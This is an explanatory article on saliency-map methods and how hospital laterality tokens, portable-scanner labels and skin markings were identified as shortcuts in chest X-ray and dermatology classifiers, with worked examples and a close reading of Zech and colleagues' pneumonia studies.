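# Heatmaps and the discovery of hospital, scanner and marker artifacts in medical imaging classifiers

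## What are these artifacts, and what does a heatmap show?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label or a probability to a picture. Researchers have trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in close-up photographs of moles. Some of these classifiers relied on features that are not signs of disease, such as a metal letter that a technician had placed beside the patient, the word PORTABLE in a corner of the X-ray, surgical ink on the skin, or a ruler.

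An *artifact* is something in an image that comes from how people took, marked or stored it, rather than from the patient's disease. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the diagnosis in the training data without being evidence of the disease. An artifact can be a shortcut, but some shortcuts are not artifacts. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by putting a tube into the chest, so a tube on an X-ray predicts a collapsed lung very well. The tube is a shortcut but not an artifact, because it comes from the treatment rather than the imaging.

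People often credit these discoveries to *heatmaps*, also known as saliency maps, which are pictures that show how much each region or pixel of an input contributes to the model's output. Whether that credit is justified depends partly on what the values in a heatmap measure.

### From pixels to a probability

Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are built from convolution layers, pooling layers and fully connected layers (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018, *Convolutional neural networks*). The input is a grid of brightness values. A convolution layer slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge, and the sums form a new grid called a feature map or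 channel. A rectifier (ReLU) sets negative values to zero, and pooling layers shrink the grids by merging neighbouring cells.

After many such rounds, the network has a stack of small maps, each responding to some complicated visual pattern. The last layer multiplies a summary of each map by a learned weight and adds the results to get one score $s$. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, converts that score into a probability.

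Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a 121-layer network of this kind on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software had extracted the disease labels from radiologists' written reports. The team shrank each image to 224×224 pixels and adjusted the network's weights to reduce this loss:

$$L = -w_+\,y\log p \;-\; w_-\,(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

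Here $y$ is 1 if the X-ray is labeled pneumonia and 0 if not, $p$ is the network's probability of pneumonia, and the constants $w_+$ and $w_-$ make the rare pneumonia cases count for more. Ignoring the constants, the loss for an X-ray labeled pneumonia is 0.69 when the output is 0.5 and 0.11 when it is 0.9. The loss depends only on the label and the probability, so a change of weights that moves the output from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the loss by the same amount whether the filters responded to cloudy tissue or to a metal letter.

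Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) argue in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that shrinking images to a low resolution removes findings that radiologists value and can increase a network's reliance on confounding factors. At 224×224 pixels, for example, a faint shadow may disappear while a block of bright metal probably remains visible.

### How clinical routine ties a marker to a disease

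Markers matter because they aren't distributed randomly between sick and healthy patients. Technicians place a *laterality marker*, an L or R token, in the X-ray field to show the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differ between hospitals. If pneumonia is far more common at one hospital than another, the style of the token predicts pneumonia.

Portable scanners create a similar link inside a single hospital. Staff use them for patients who, according to Zech and colleagues, are too unstable to travel to the radiology department. When the scanner prints a label on the image showing that it is portable, the label marks a group of patients whose rate of disease differs from that of other patients. In dermatology, clinicians draw on the skin around lesions they plan to remove and measure the ones that worry them, so ink and rulers can appear more often beside suspicious moles.

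Researchers can also create the link when they assemble data. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee describe detectors trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so that every systematic difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. The image source is then a *confounder*, a factor related to both the image's appearance and the diagnosis. Hospital and ward are confounders in the examples above.

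### What the test scores measure

A classifier outputs scores, and someone chooses the threshold above which a score counts as positive. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that score above the threshold, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases that score below it. Suppose three patients with melanoma score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.55 and 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, the sensitivity is 2/3 and the specificity is 1/2. At 0.7, the sensitivity falls to 1/3 and the specificity rises to 1.

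The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) requires no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so random scoring gives 0.5. In the example, the diseased patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

An artifact can hurt one measure of a classifier's performance more than another. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a melanoma classifier on three sets of 130 lesions. Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reported that ink raised the melanoma scores and significantly lowered specificity, because harmless moles crossed the threshold for melanoma.

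An *internal test* uses unseen images from the same sources as the training data. An *external test*, or cross-site validation, uses images from a hospital or dataset that supplied no training data. The *generalization gap* is the difference between the two results. Internal tests detect shortcuts poorly because the same artifacts still accompany the same diagnoses, so the shortcut keeps working. The gap also depends on other differences between the datasets, such as label quality. Zech and colleagues point out that a model can even perform better externally than internally. For example, a model whose own hospital has noisy labels might score higher on an outside set of clear cases selected and labelled by a physician.

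### The plain gradient

The oldest of the five heatmap methods here starts from a linear model. If a class score were just a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would tell how important its pixel was. A deep network is far from linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated it by a linear function in the neighbourhood of one image $I_0$:

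$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T}I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

$S_c$ is the score for class $c$ before the network converts scores into probabilities. A single backward pass through the network computes $w_{ij}$, the derivative of $S_c$ with respect to each pixel, and the heatmap shows its absolute value, $M_{ij}=|w_{ij}|$. For a colour image, the heatmap shows each pixel's largest absolute value across the colour channels.

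A bright pixel in this map is one where a small change would alter the score a lot, which doesn't mean that the pixel produced the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at $x=1$, so the gradient at $x=2$ is zero and the method gives $x$ no credit. Similarly, a marker that has pushed the score onto a plateau could be missing from the map.

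Taking absolute values also removes the sign, so the map doesn't show whether a marker raises or lowers the disease score. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that in a network with many outputs, pixel-gradient maps for different classes look nearly identical.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked from the other end of the network. Their method, class activation mapping (CAM), needs an architecture in which the last convolution layer feeds a pooling step that reduces each channel to one number, followed directly by the output layer. Let $a_k(p)$ be the value of channel $k$ at grid position $p$, and $w_k$ the weight of that channel for the disease in question. The score is

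$$s=\sum_k w_k\sum_p a_k(p)=\sum_p M(p),\qquad\text{where}\quad M(p)=\sum_k w_k\,a_k(p)$$

Swapping the order of the sums is the whole trick. The score becomes a total over grid positions, and $M(p)$ is the amount that position $p$ contributes. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and lays it on top as colour. (Pooling properly takes an average, which divides everything by the number of cells and leaves the pattern unchanged.)

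As an example, suppose a 3×3 grid has two channels. Channel 1 responds to cloudy lung tissue and has a weight of 0.5 for pneumonia. Channel 2 responds to metal and has a weight of 1, because metal tokens were correlated with pneumonia in the training data.

| Row of the grid | Channel 1 (tissue) | Channel 2 (metal) | Map: 0.5 × channel 1 + 1 × channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
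| Middle | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 |

Channel 1 adds up to 4 and channel 2 to 3, so the score is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 5. The cells of the map also add up to 5, and the top left corner contributes 3 of that. If the output layer adds a constant of −4, the score becomes 5 − 4 = 1 and the sigmoid returns a probability of 0.73. Without the token, the score would be 2 − 4 = −2 and the probability 0.12.

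Now suppose the metal channel were zero everywhere and the tissue channel had a 6 in the top left corner. The map would be identical. Because the method adds the channels together, the map doesn't show whether metal or tissue produced the 3 in that corner, and the person looking at the overlay supplies that interpretation.

### Grad-CAM

CAM works only for networks with the right last layers. Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, removes the restriction by estimating the channel weights from gradients. For a class score $y^c$ and feature maps $A^k$ with $Z$ cells each,

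$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

The first formula measures how much the score would change if channel $k$ rose slightly at one position, averaged over all positions. The second adds up the channels at each position, using those averages as weights, and sets negative totals to zero. In the 3×3 example, the score changes by 0.5 for each unit added to channel 1 and by 1 for each unit added to channel 2, wherever the unit is added, so Grad-CAM gives exactly the CAM weights. In networks with more layers after the feature maps, the weights are only a linear approximation of what those layers do.

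Grad-CAM's final ReLU can hide artifacts that lower the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because they wanted only features that raise the score, and without it their maps located objects less well. But a token can just as well come from a hospital with little pneumonia and lower the score. If the metal channel had a weight of −1, CAM would show −3 in the corner and Grad-CAM would show 0. To see the token, an investigator would have to run Grad-CAM on the negated score.

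### Integrated and expected gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with the plateau problem by collecting gradients along a whole path instead of at one point. Their method, integrated gradients, needs a *baseline* image $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, often a black one. The path runs in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image $x$, and pixel $i$ receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

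In the one-variable case with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 − 0 gives 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

The factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ brings a blind spot with it. Where the image is as black as the baseline, the factor is zero and so is the attribution, however much the blackness matters to the model. That is awkward for X-rays, where air is usually dark. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, therefore replaced the single baseline by many reference images $x'$ drawn from a dataset $D$, and averaged:

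$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

These *expected gradients* add up to the difference between the output for this image and the average output for the references. DeGrave and colleagues used COVID-negative X-rays from the training data as references, so their maps show why an X-ray's score differs from that of a typical negative one. The choice of references can matter. If they all had the same token in the same place as the image under study, the difference at those pixels would be zero and the token would not show up on the map. To check this choice, the team also tried references from an outside dataset and got similar maps.

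Both methods come with theorems, which are easy to overinterpret. Sundararajan and colleagues presented integrated gradients as the unique method of its type with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and then prove four characterizations of their own. Completeness guarantees that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and for a baseline, but not that a radiologist who looks at the map will understand what the model responded to.

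### Why a coarse map cannot isolate a marker

CAM and Grad-CAM heatmaps have the same grid as the network layer they are computed from. In the 121-layer network that Zech and colleagues used, this grid is 7×7 and the input is 224×224 pixels, so each cell corresponds to 32×32 pixels. If the X-ray covers 35 centimetres of the patient, each cell is 5 centimetres wide. A token and the shoulder next to it can easily fall in the same cell, and because each cell has a single value, the heatmap cannot separate them.

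Enlarging the map to the size of the image makes this hard to see, because interpolation turns the 49 numbers into a smooth glow that seems to have a precise centre. Interpolation adds no information. Each number also depends on pixels outside its own block, because earlier convolutions mixed in values from neighbouring cells.

Zhou and colleagues thought the network GoogLeNet located everyday objects inaccurately because its grid was only 7×7. They removed some of its layers to get a 14×14 grid, in which each cell still covers 16×16 pixels, and the error in locating objects fell from 49% to 43%.

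One of the published heatmaps for CheXNet is from a patient with a collapsed right lung and a chest tube. The caption, by a practicing radiologist, says that the model "detects the abnormal lung". It may have, but Zech and colleagues note that chest tubes frequently appear in the positive pneumothorax cases in CheXNet's dataset, and a map this coarse would look much the same if the model had responded to the tube.

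Gradients, integrated gradients and expected gradients avoid this limit by giving every pixel its own value. But the resulting maps are harder to read because, according to Erion and colleagues, they are often noisy and tend to highlight background pixels that seem unimportant.

### Four jobs in an artifact investigation

Discovering an artifact involves four tasks: noticing that something is wrong with the classifier, identifying the cue responsible, proving that the model uses it, and measuring how much it matters. A method that is good at one task may be useless for another. DeGrave and colleagues used a different tool for each of the first three. They found that performance fell on X-rays from other sources, used heatmaps to identify possible cues, including laterality markers, and swapped markers between images to see whether the model's output changed.

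In principle, a heatmap could help people notice that a classifier relies on an artifact. If it highlights the corner of a chest X-ray, far from the lungs, viewers should be suspicious. This works only if the artifact appears where the disease could not be, and if someone looks at the right images while alert to the possibility of artifacts. How often people do so has to be tested by experiment. A cue spread over the whole image, such as a scanner's contrast setting, produces no suspicious spot on the heatmap.

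A heatmap only partly identifies an artifact, because it shows a location and the viewer must work out what the classifier is using there. This works well for a token on an empty background but badly for a chest tube in front of a diseased lung, where the highlighted area can contain both.

It is hard to prove from a heatmap that a model relies on an artifact, even though the map is computed from the model's own numbers. An odd highlight may come from a fault in the model or in the method that drew the map, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the two are hard to distinguish by experiment. Path methods also evaluate the model on dimmed or blended X-rays that no scanner produced. An *edit test* is more direct because it changes only one feature of the image, such as the marker, and records how the output changes. As a control, DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches of the same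 size.

Completeness lets an investigator say what share of one image's score a method assigns to the marker, but the share depends on the method. If a score is the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$ and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients assigns all of it to $x_1$, while the Shapley-Shubik method from economics assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". A hospital needs to know how many diagnoses would change without the marker, and even an agreed share doesn't measure that. To find out, someone has to remove the marker, or find patients who never had it, and recompute the sensitivity, specificity and AUC.

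## How were hospital tokens and portable-scanner labels found in chest X-ray models?

In 2018, a single group made two discoveries about chest X-ray networks. The first concerned the metal laterality token, and the second concerned the word PORTABLE. They involved different networks and different heatmaps, and the evidence for one is stronger than for the other.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues first described the hospital token in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, a July 2018 preprint on pneumonia detection. The journal version followed in November. Zech described the PORTABLE label in a blog post soon after the preprint.

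### Three hospital systems with different rates of pneumonia

Zech and colleagues wanted to know whether a pneumonia network that worked on one hospital's X-rays would also work on another's. They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Positive for pneumonia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
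| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

The pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai is about 28 times the rate at NIH, and the paper gives two reasons. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, whereas all of the Indiana patients were outpatients. The rule for labelling a report positive was also more liberal at Mount Sinai than at the other two sites. Mount Sinai's X-rays came without labels, so the team labelled 405 radiology reports by hand and trained software to label the rest. They counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. So 34.2% is closer to the share of X-rays on which a radiologist raised the possibility of pneumonia than to the share of patients who had it.

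Whatever the reason for the difference, a network that can identify an X-ray as coming from Mount Sinai can reduce its training loss by raising the predicted probability.

The team reproduced CheXNet, the 121-layer pneumonia network, and trained three versions of it: one on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both. They assigned each NIH and Mount Sinai patient to only one of the training, tuning and test groups, so no network was trained on a test patient's X-rays. They used all the Indiana X-rays as an external test.

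### A score that was too good

The AUCs of the three networks were as follows.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks did significantly worse on external tests than on internal ones in three of five comparisons: the NIH network tested at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network tested at NIH, and the pooled network tested at Indiana, where its AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815. The two networks trained at a single site did not do significantly worse at Indiana than at their own sites.

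The pooled network's 0.815 was the highest of the three Indiana scores, so the fall from 0.931 may not mean that pooling the data harmed it, although Indiana has too few positive X-rays to rank the networks reliably. The 0.931 is harder to explain. The network scored that high when the team tested it on Mount Sinai and NIH patients together, but it scored only 0.805 on the same Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on the same NIH patients separately, about the same as the networks trained at one site.

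Specificity follows the same pattern. For each test set, the team set the threshold so that the network caught 95% of the positive X-rays. On the mixed test set, the pooled network correctly cleared 70.6% of the negative ones. It cleared 45.1% on Mount Sinai's patients alone, 23.4% on NIH's alone, and 23.0% at Indiana, so a hospital that bought the network because of its 70.6% specificity might get only about a third of that.

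### How far the hospital alone gets you

Suppose a program ignores the X-ray and outputs only whether it came from the hospital with more pneumonia. Let $p$ be the share of positive X-rays that come from that hospital, and $q$ the share of negative ones. Now draw one positive and one negative X-ray at random. The program ranks them correctly if the positive one comes from the high-rate hospital and the negative one from the other, which has probability $p(1-q)$. If both come from the same hospital, the two scores are equal, and the AUC counts a tie as half. Therefore

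$$\mathrm{AUC}=p(1-q)+\tfrac12\big[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\big]=\frac12+\frac{p-q}{2}$$

The formula holds for any single yes-or-no cue. For NIH and Mount Sinai, $p$ is 14,515 out of 15,868 positive X-rays, or 0.915, and $q$ is 27,881 out of 138,648 negative ones, or 0.201. A program that used only the hospital, and nothing about the lungs, would therefore have an AUC of 0.857.

Zech and colleagues added this comparison after outside reviewers had seen the work, and they report 0.861, a figure for the test patients only. The accuracy, sensitivity and specificity they give for Mount Sinai's test set imply that about 35.7% of its X-rays were positive, a little more than in the full dataset, which accounts for most of the difference.

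The Mount Sinai network, which did look at lungs, scored 0.862 on the same mixed test set.

The same reasoning can take the 0.931 apart. Going by the full dataset, 73.1% of all positive-negative pairs combine a positive X-ray from Mount Sinai with a negative one from NIH. Another 18.4% lie within Mount Sinai, 6.8% lie within NIH, and the remaining 1.7% combine a positive NIH X-ray with a negative Mount Sinai one. Imagine a program that places every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray, and within each hospital ranks patients exactly as well as the pooled network did. Its AUC would be

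$$0.731\times 1+0.184\times 0.805+0.068\times 0.733+0.017\times 0=0.929$$

The pooled network scored 0.931, which is what sorting by hospital would produce. The networks trained on images from only one hospital could not learn the difference in rates, and they scored much lower. This doesn't prove that the pooled network sorted by hospital, because sick Mount Sinai patients may also have had more visible disease than healthy NIH patients.

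The table of AUCs alone, without any heatmap, showed that something other than pneumonia was probably contributing to the score.

### Can a network tell which hospital took the X-ray?

A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can identify the hospital from the X-ray. After getting the pneumonia results, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system. It was correct on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test X-rays (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%). They also analyzed the features inside a network with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of images differs most. The hospital system accounted for more of the variation in those features than pneumonia did.

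Later groups found the same in other collections. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to tell apart four public datasets, one each from the NIH, a Boston hospital, Stanford and a hospital in Spain. They used only X-rays in which the beam enters through the patient's back, which should have excluded most bedside portable scans, because technicians usually take those from the front. The network still identified the source almost perfectly. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, gave several kinds of network the same task on the same four datasets, then repeated it after simple transformations of the images to identify what reveals the source.

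These results show that the information is available, but a network trained to find pneumonia may not use it.

### What the heatmaps of the hospital network showed

To find out where in the image this information lay, Zech and colleagues applied class activation mapping to the hospital network. Its last feature grid has 7×7 regions. For each region $(i,j)$ and each hospital system $h$, they took the class activation value plus the output layer's constant as a score $Y^h_{ij}$, and then converted the three scores into a probability:

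$$ P_{ij}(\text{NIH})=\frac{e^{Y^{\text{NIH}}_{ij}}}{e^{Y^{\text{NIH}}_{ij}}+e^{Y^{\text{MSH}}_{ij}}+e^{Y^{\text{IU}}_{ij}}}$$

$P_{ij}$ is roughly what the network's prediction would be if every region of the image looked like region $(i,j)$. In 100 test X-rays from NIH, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions, with a range of 21 to 49. On average, the corners contributed most.

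So an ordinary map of this network would be bright nearly everywhere. To make individual features visible, the team drew a second map, taking the NIH score minus the other two scores for each region and then subtracting the mean over the whole image. Suppose 48 regions have a value of 4 and the one containing the token has a value of 9. The mean is 4.1, so the token's region shows 4.9 and all the others show −0.1. The map then has a single bright spot, although each of the dull regions was also evidence for the correct hospital.

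The token stood out in these second maps. The team published a few examples and concluded that the network had learned to detect the token. They also noted that site-specific tokens alone make it trivial to recognise the hospital.

Heatmaps were useful here because they pointed to a specific suspected artifact that could be checked. The maps in the paper show what a network trained only to recognise hospitals responded to. None shows the pneumonia network responding to the metal token, although the finding is usually described that way. The paper states only that models "can leverage" such features when they are correlated with disease.

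The count of 35.7 regions also means that removing the token might change very little. Without it, a pneumonia network could probably still recognise the hospital from the rest of the image, through what the authors suggest are differences in acquisition, image processing and compression. This is uncertain because convolutions mix in values from neighbouring areas, so a token may contribute to the certainty of a prediction made from a region in the middle of the chest. Covering the token and running the hospital network again would have shown how much of the 99.95% depended on it, but the authors report no such test. They describe heatmaps as one of the "inexact" methods for finding out which features drive a prediction.

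### Inverted colours that the authors saw by eye

The team then tested whether a network could recognise departments within a single hospital. They took Mount Sinai's portable X-rays, 28,841 from inpatient wards and 2,235 from the emergency department, and trained a network to tell the two apart. It correctly classified every test image, 5,805 from the wards and 449 from the emergency department.

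The explanation, found later, was that the wards had used Konica Minolta scanners and the emergency department had used Fujifilm scanners. Mount Sinai's image archive held the Fujifilm X-rays in inverted colours, so air appeared white instead of black. These X-rays also had distinctive text indicating the patient's side and the use of a portable scanner. Zech and colleagues wrote that these features "only became apparent to us after manual image review."

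The inverted X-rays looked like photographic negatives, but the researchers missed the inversion while training and testing networks on tens of thousands of images. They found it by looking at the X-rays. They published no heatmaps of the department network. Heatmaps might have drawn attention to the text, but the inversion changes the brightness of the entire image, so a map would have no particular place to highlight. No one tested whether the network relied on the colours, the text or both. Every scan in this comparison was portable, so the word PORTABLE could have distinguished the departments only by its presence or style on the Fujifilm images.

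A network may detect a cue perfectly and still find it almost useless for predicting disease. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department, at 41.1% against 32.8%. In the formula above, these rates and the sizes of the two groups give $p=0.942$, $q=0.919$ and an AUC of 0.51. The department was as easy to recognise as the hospital, but it predicted pneumonia barely better than chance, whereas the difference between NIH and Mount Sinai gave an AUC of 0.857.

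### Changing the link between hospital and disease

The strongest evidence that the pneumonia network used the hospital an X-ray came from to make its predictions comes from an experiment that varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. The researchers assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women, and only the division of cases between the hospitals changed. They trained a new network on each cohort and tested it on held-out patients from that cohort and on patients from Indiana.

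The third column below is the AUC that the formula gives for the hospital alone, and the last two are the AUCs that Zech and colleagues measured.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital alone | Internal test | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
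| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the internal and Indiana AUCs were nearly the same (0.739 and 0.732). As the rates moved apart in either direction, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell, and the difference between them was significant in all four unbalanced cohorts. The direction of the imbalance also had some effect, perhaps because pneumonia was easier to detect at Mount Sinai. The single-site networks had AUCs of 0.802 there and 0.750 at NIH.

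This is much better evidence than the original comparison between hospitals. NIH, Mount Sinai and Indiana differ in patients, labels, scanners and much else, any of which could cause a gap. Here the hospitals stay the same and only the correlation between hospital and disease changes.

The composition of the internal test set changed along with that of the training set. When nearly all the cases in a test set come from one hospital, a network gets a higher score if it happens to give that hospital's X-rays higher values. Separating this effect from the effect of training would require running the balanced network on the unbalanced test sets, and the paper doesn't include that result. The Indiana test set was the same for all five networks, so the decline there must come from training. The size of that decline is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the balanced network, 0.645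 to 0.819, overlaps with the interval for the lowest-scoring network, 0.552 to 0.730.

A larger study, *When More is Less* (2023), supports the general conclusion. It covers models trained on combinations of four public chest X-ray datasets for nine diagnoses. In 43% of the settings, adding data from a second hospital lowered the model's accuracy on whichever group of patients it handled worst. Balancing the data, as in the middle row of the table, removed the problem only sometimes.

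The engineered cohorts don't show which feature the pneumonia network used to identify where an X-ray came from. It could have been the token, the compression, or something no one has named. The hospital network responded to tokens, and the pneumonia network responded to the hospital, but nobody showed that the pneumonia network identified the hospital by its tokens.

### The word PORTABLE

Zech's blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* (2018), shows the more usual kind of heatmap, which explains predictions of disease. The network was trained only on NIH X-rays, so it could not exploit differences between hospitals, and any shortcut had to come from within the NIH data.

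Zech again used class activation mapping with a 7×7 grid, and scored each region by

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{region}}}{p_{\text{baseline}}}$$

where $p_{\text{region}}$ is the probability of disease based on that region and $p_{\text{baseline}}$ is the rate of the disease in the population. A region at twice the baseline scores +0.69, one at half the baseline scores −0.69, and one that adds nothing scores 0.

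The first patient in the post had an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). The map was high over the heart, as it should be, but also at the edges of the image, on the word PORTABLE and on the L marker, which Zech thought probably belonged to that portable machine. In a second patient with an enlarged heart, the map was again positive over the heart but negative around the marker in the upper right corner. This X-ray came from a regular scanner, and Zech suggested that the network had lowered its estimate because patients X-rayed on regular scanners tend to be less ill. A Grad-CAM map would not have shown the negative area, because it sets negative contributions to zero.

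The maps for pneumonia were worse. The network gave one patient a 5% probability of pneumonia, compared with a baseline of 1.2%, which was higher than for 97.5% of the X-rays in the dataset. The signs of possible pneumonia were in the lower right lung, but two of the most worrying parts of that lung had negative values, and the largest positive contributions came from the lower edges of the image. For another patient, given a 2.4% probability, the map was strongly negative over the abnormal area in the upper right lung and positive on the word PORTABLE, the markers and the bottom edge. Zech's impression was that the network relied on such features more for pneumonia than for enlarged hearts, probably because the signs of pneumonia are harder to detect.

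Unlike the maps in the paper, those in the post connect the marker and the label directly to a prediction of disease, but they are still weak evidence. The grid is too coarse to separate the word PORTABLE from its surroundings. Portable X-rays may also be framed differently from regular ones, which would fit the high values along the edges. If so, the model might be using something next to the label rather than the label itself. The post also shows only a handful of patients.

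It would have helped to compare the network's predictions for portable and regular scans, but, as Zech points out, the NIH metadata did not record which scans were portable. An edit test would also have helped, and it needs no metadata. It would involve painting over the word PORTABLE and running the network again to see whether the probability of pneumonia falls. The post doesn't include one. Zech is suitably careful, writing that the network "appears" to use the information and that the examples "suggest" it can identify portable scans. The journal article mentions only as a possibility, in its discussion, that a pneumonia network might assign a higher probability to portable scans, and adds that such a cue could also work at other hospitals.

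It is also unclear how typical these maps were. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained the same type of 121-layer network on the NIH dataset and computed Grad-CAM maps for its decisions at the NIH and at hospitals in Stanford and Hanoi. For each map, they divided the share of the heatmap that fell on the chest by the share of the image the chest occupied. An evenly spread map would score 1. For findings the network flagged as present, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67, and fewer than 3% of the maps scored below 1.

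If most of Zech's network's predictions had depended on corners and edges, one might expect lower values from such a similar network. But the two results are compatible. A map can be concentrated on the chest and still give some weight to a marker. These values also cover only findings that crossed the network's threshold, and Zech's pneumonia patients, with probabilities of 5% and 2.4%, may not have crossed it. The more discouraging result for anyone hoping to catch shortcuts this way is that at the NIH the maps for wrong flags were just as concentrated on the chest as the maps for correct ones. When Chapagai and colleagues used this concentration to tell wrong flags from right ones, the AUC was 0.484, no better than a coin toss. (Some of the "wrong" flags may have been right, since software had extracted the NIH labels from reports.)

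### Has anyone removed the markers?

The direct test would be to erase or swap the tokens and PORTABLE labels in X-rays like Zech's and measure how much a pneumonia network's predictions change. No one seems to have published this test, but several experiments come close.

DeGrave and colleagues found that swapping laterality markers changed the output of COVID-19 detectors significantly more than swapping random patches did. This shows that a disease classifier can depend on such a marker, but in their data the marker was far more strongly correlated with the diagnosis than it was at NIH.

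*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) reports the nearest equivalent for printed text. A network trained to recognise frontal X-rays from images with their text intact became significantly less accurate and less sensitive when the researchers removed the text from the test images. Networks trained without text performed well, whether the researchers had blocked the text out or filled the gap with an imitation of its surroundings. So a network can depend on writing in an X-ray even when the anatomy is sufficient for the task. However, the task was to recognise the view, not a disease, and a label may be much more informative about the view.

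In the most recent study, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used unedited images to test MedCLIP, a network pre-trained on chest X-rays and medical text. They froze its image network and attached 17 small classifiers, called probes, at successive depths to see how early the network becomes confident about a diagnosis. Earlier experiments with artificial artifacts had found that noise spread over the whole image affects the early layers, whereas a small square affects the late ones. The depth at which confidence jumps might therefore indicate what kind of shortcut a network is using.

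One of their datasets was PadChest, from the Spanish hospital, which had used Philips and Imaging Dynamics scanners. Collapsed lungs were much more common in the Philips images, which made up 78 of the 82 positive X-rays in the test set but only about half of the negative ones. By the formula for a single cue, the manufacturer's name alone would give an AUC of 0.73. The final probe scored 0.875 on all the X-rays together, 0.801 on the Philips images and 0.852 on the Imaging Dynamics images. As with Mount Sinai and the NIH, the combined score was higher than either separate score, but this could be due to chance because only four of the Imaging Dynamics X-rays were positive.

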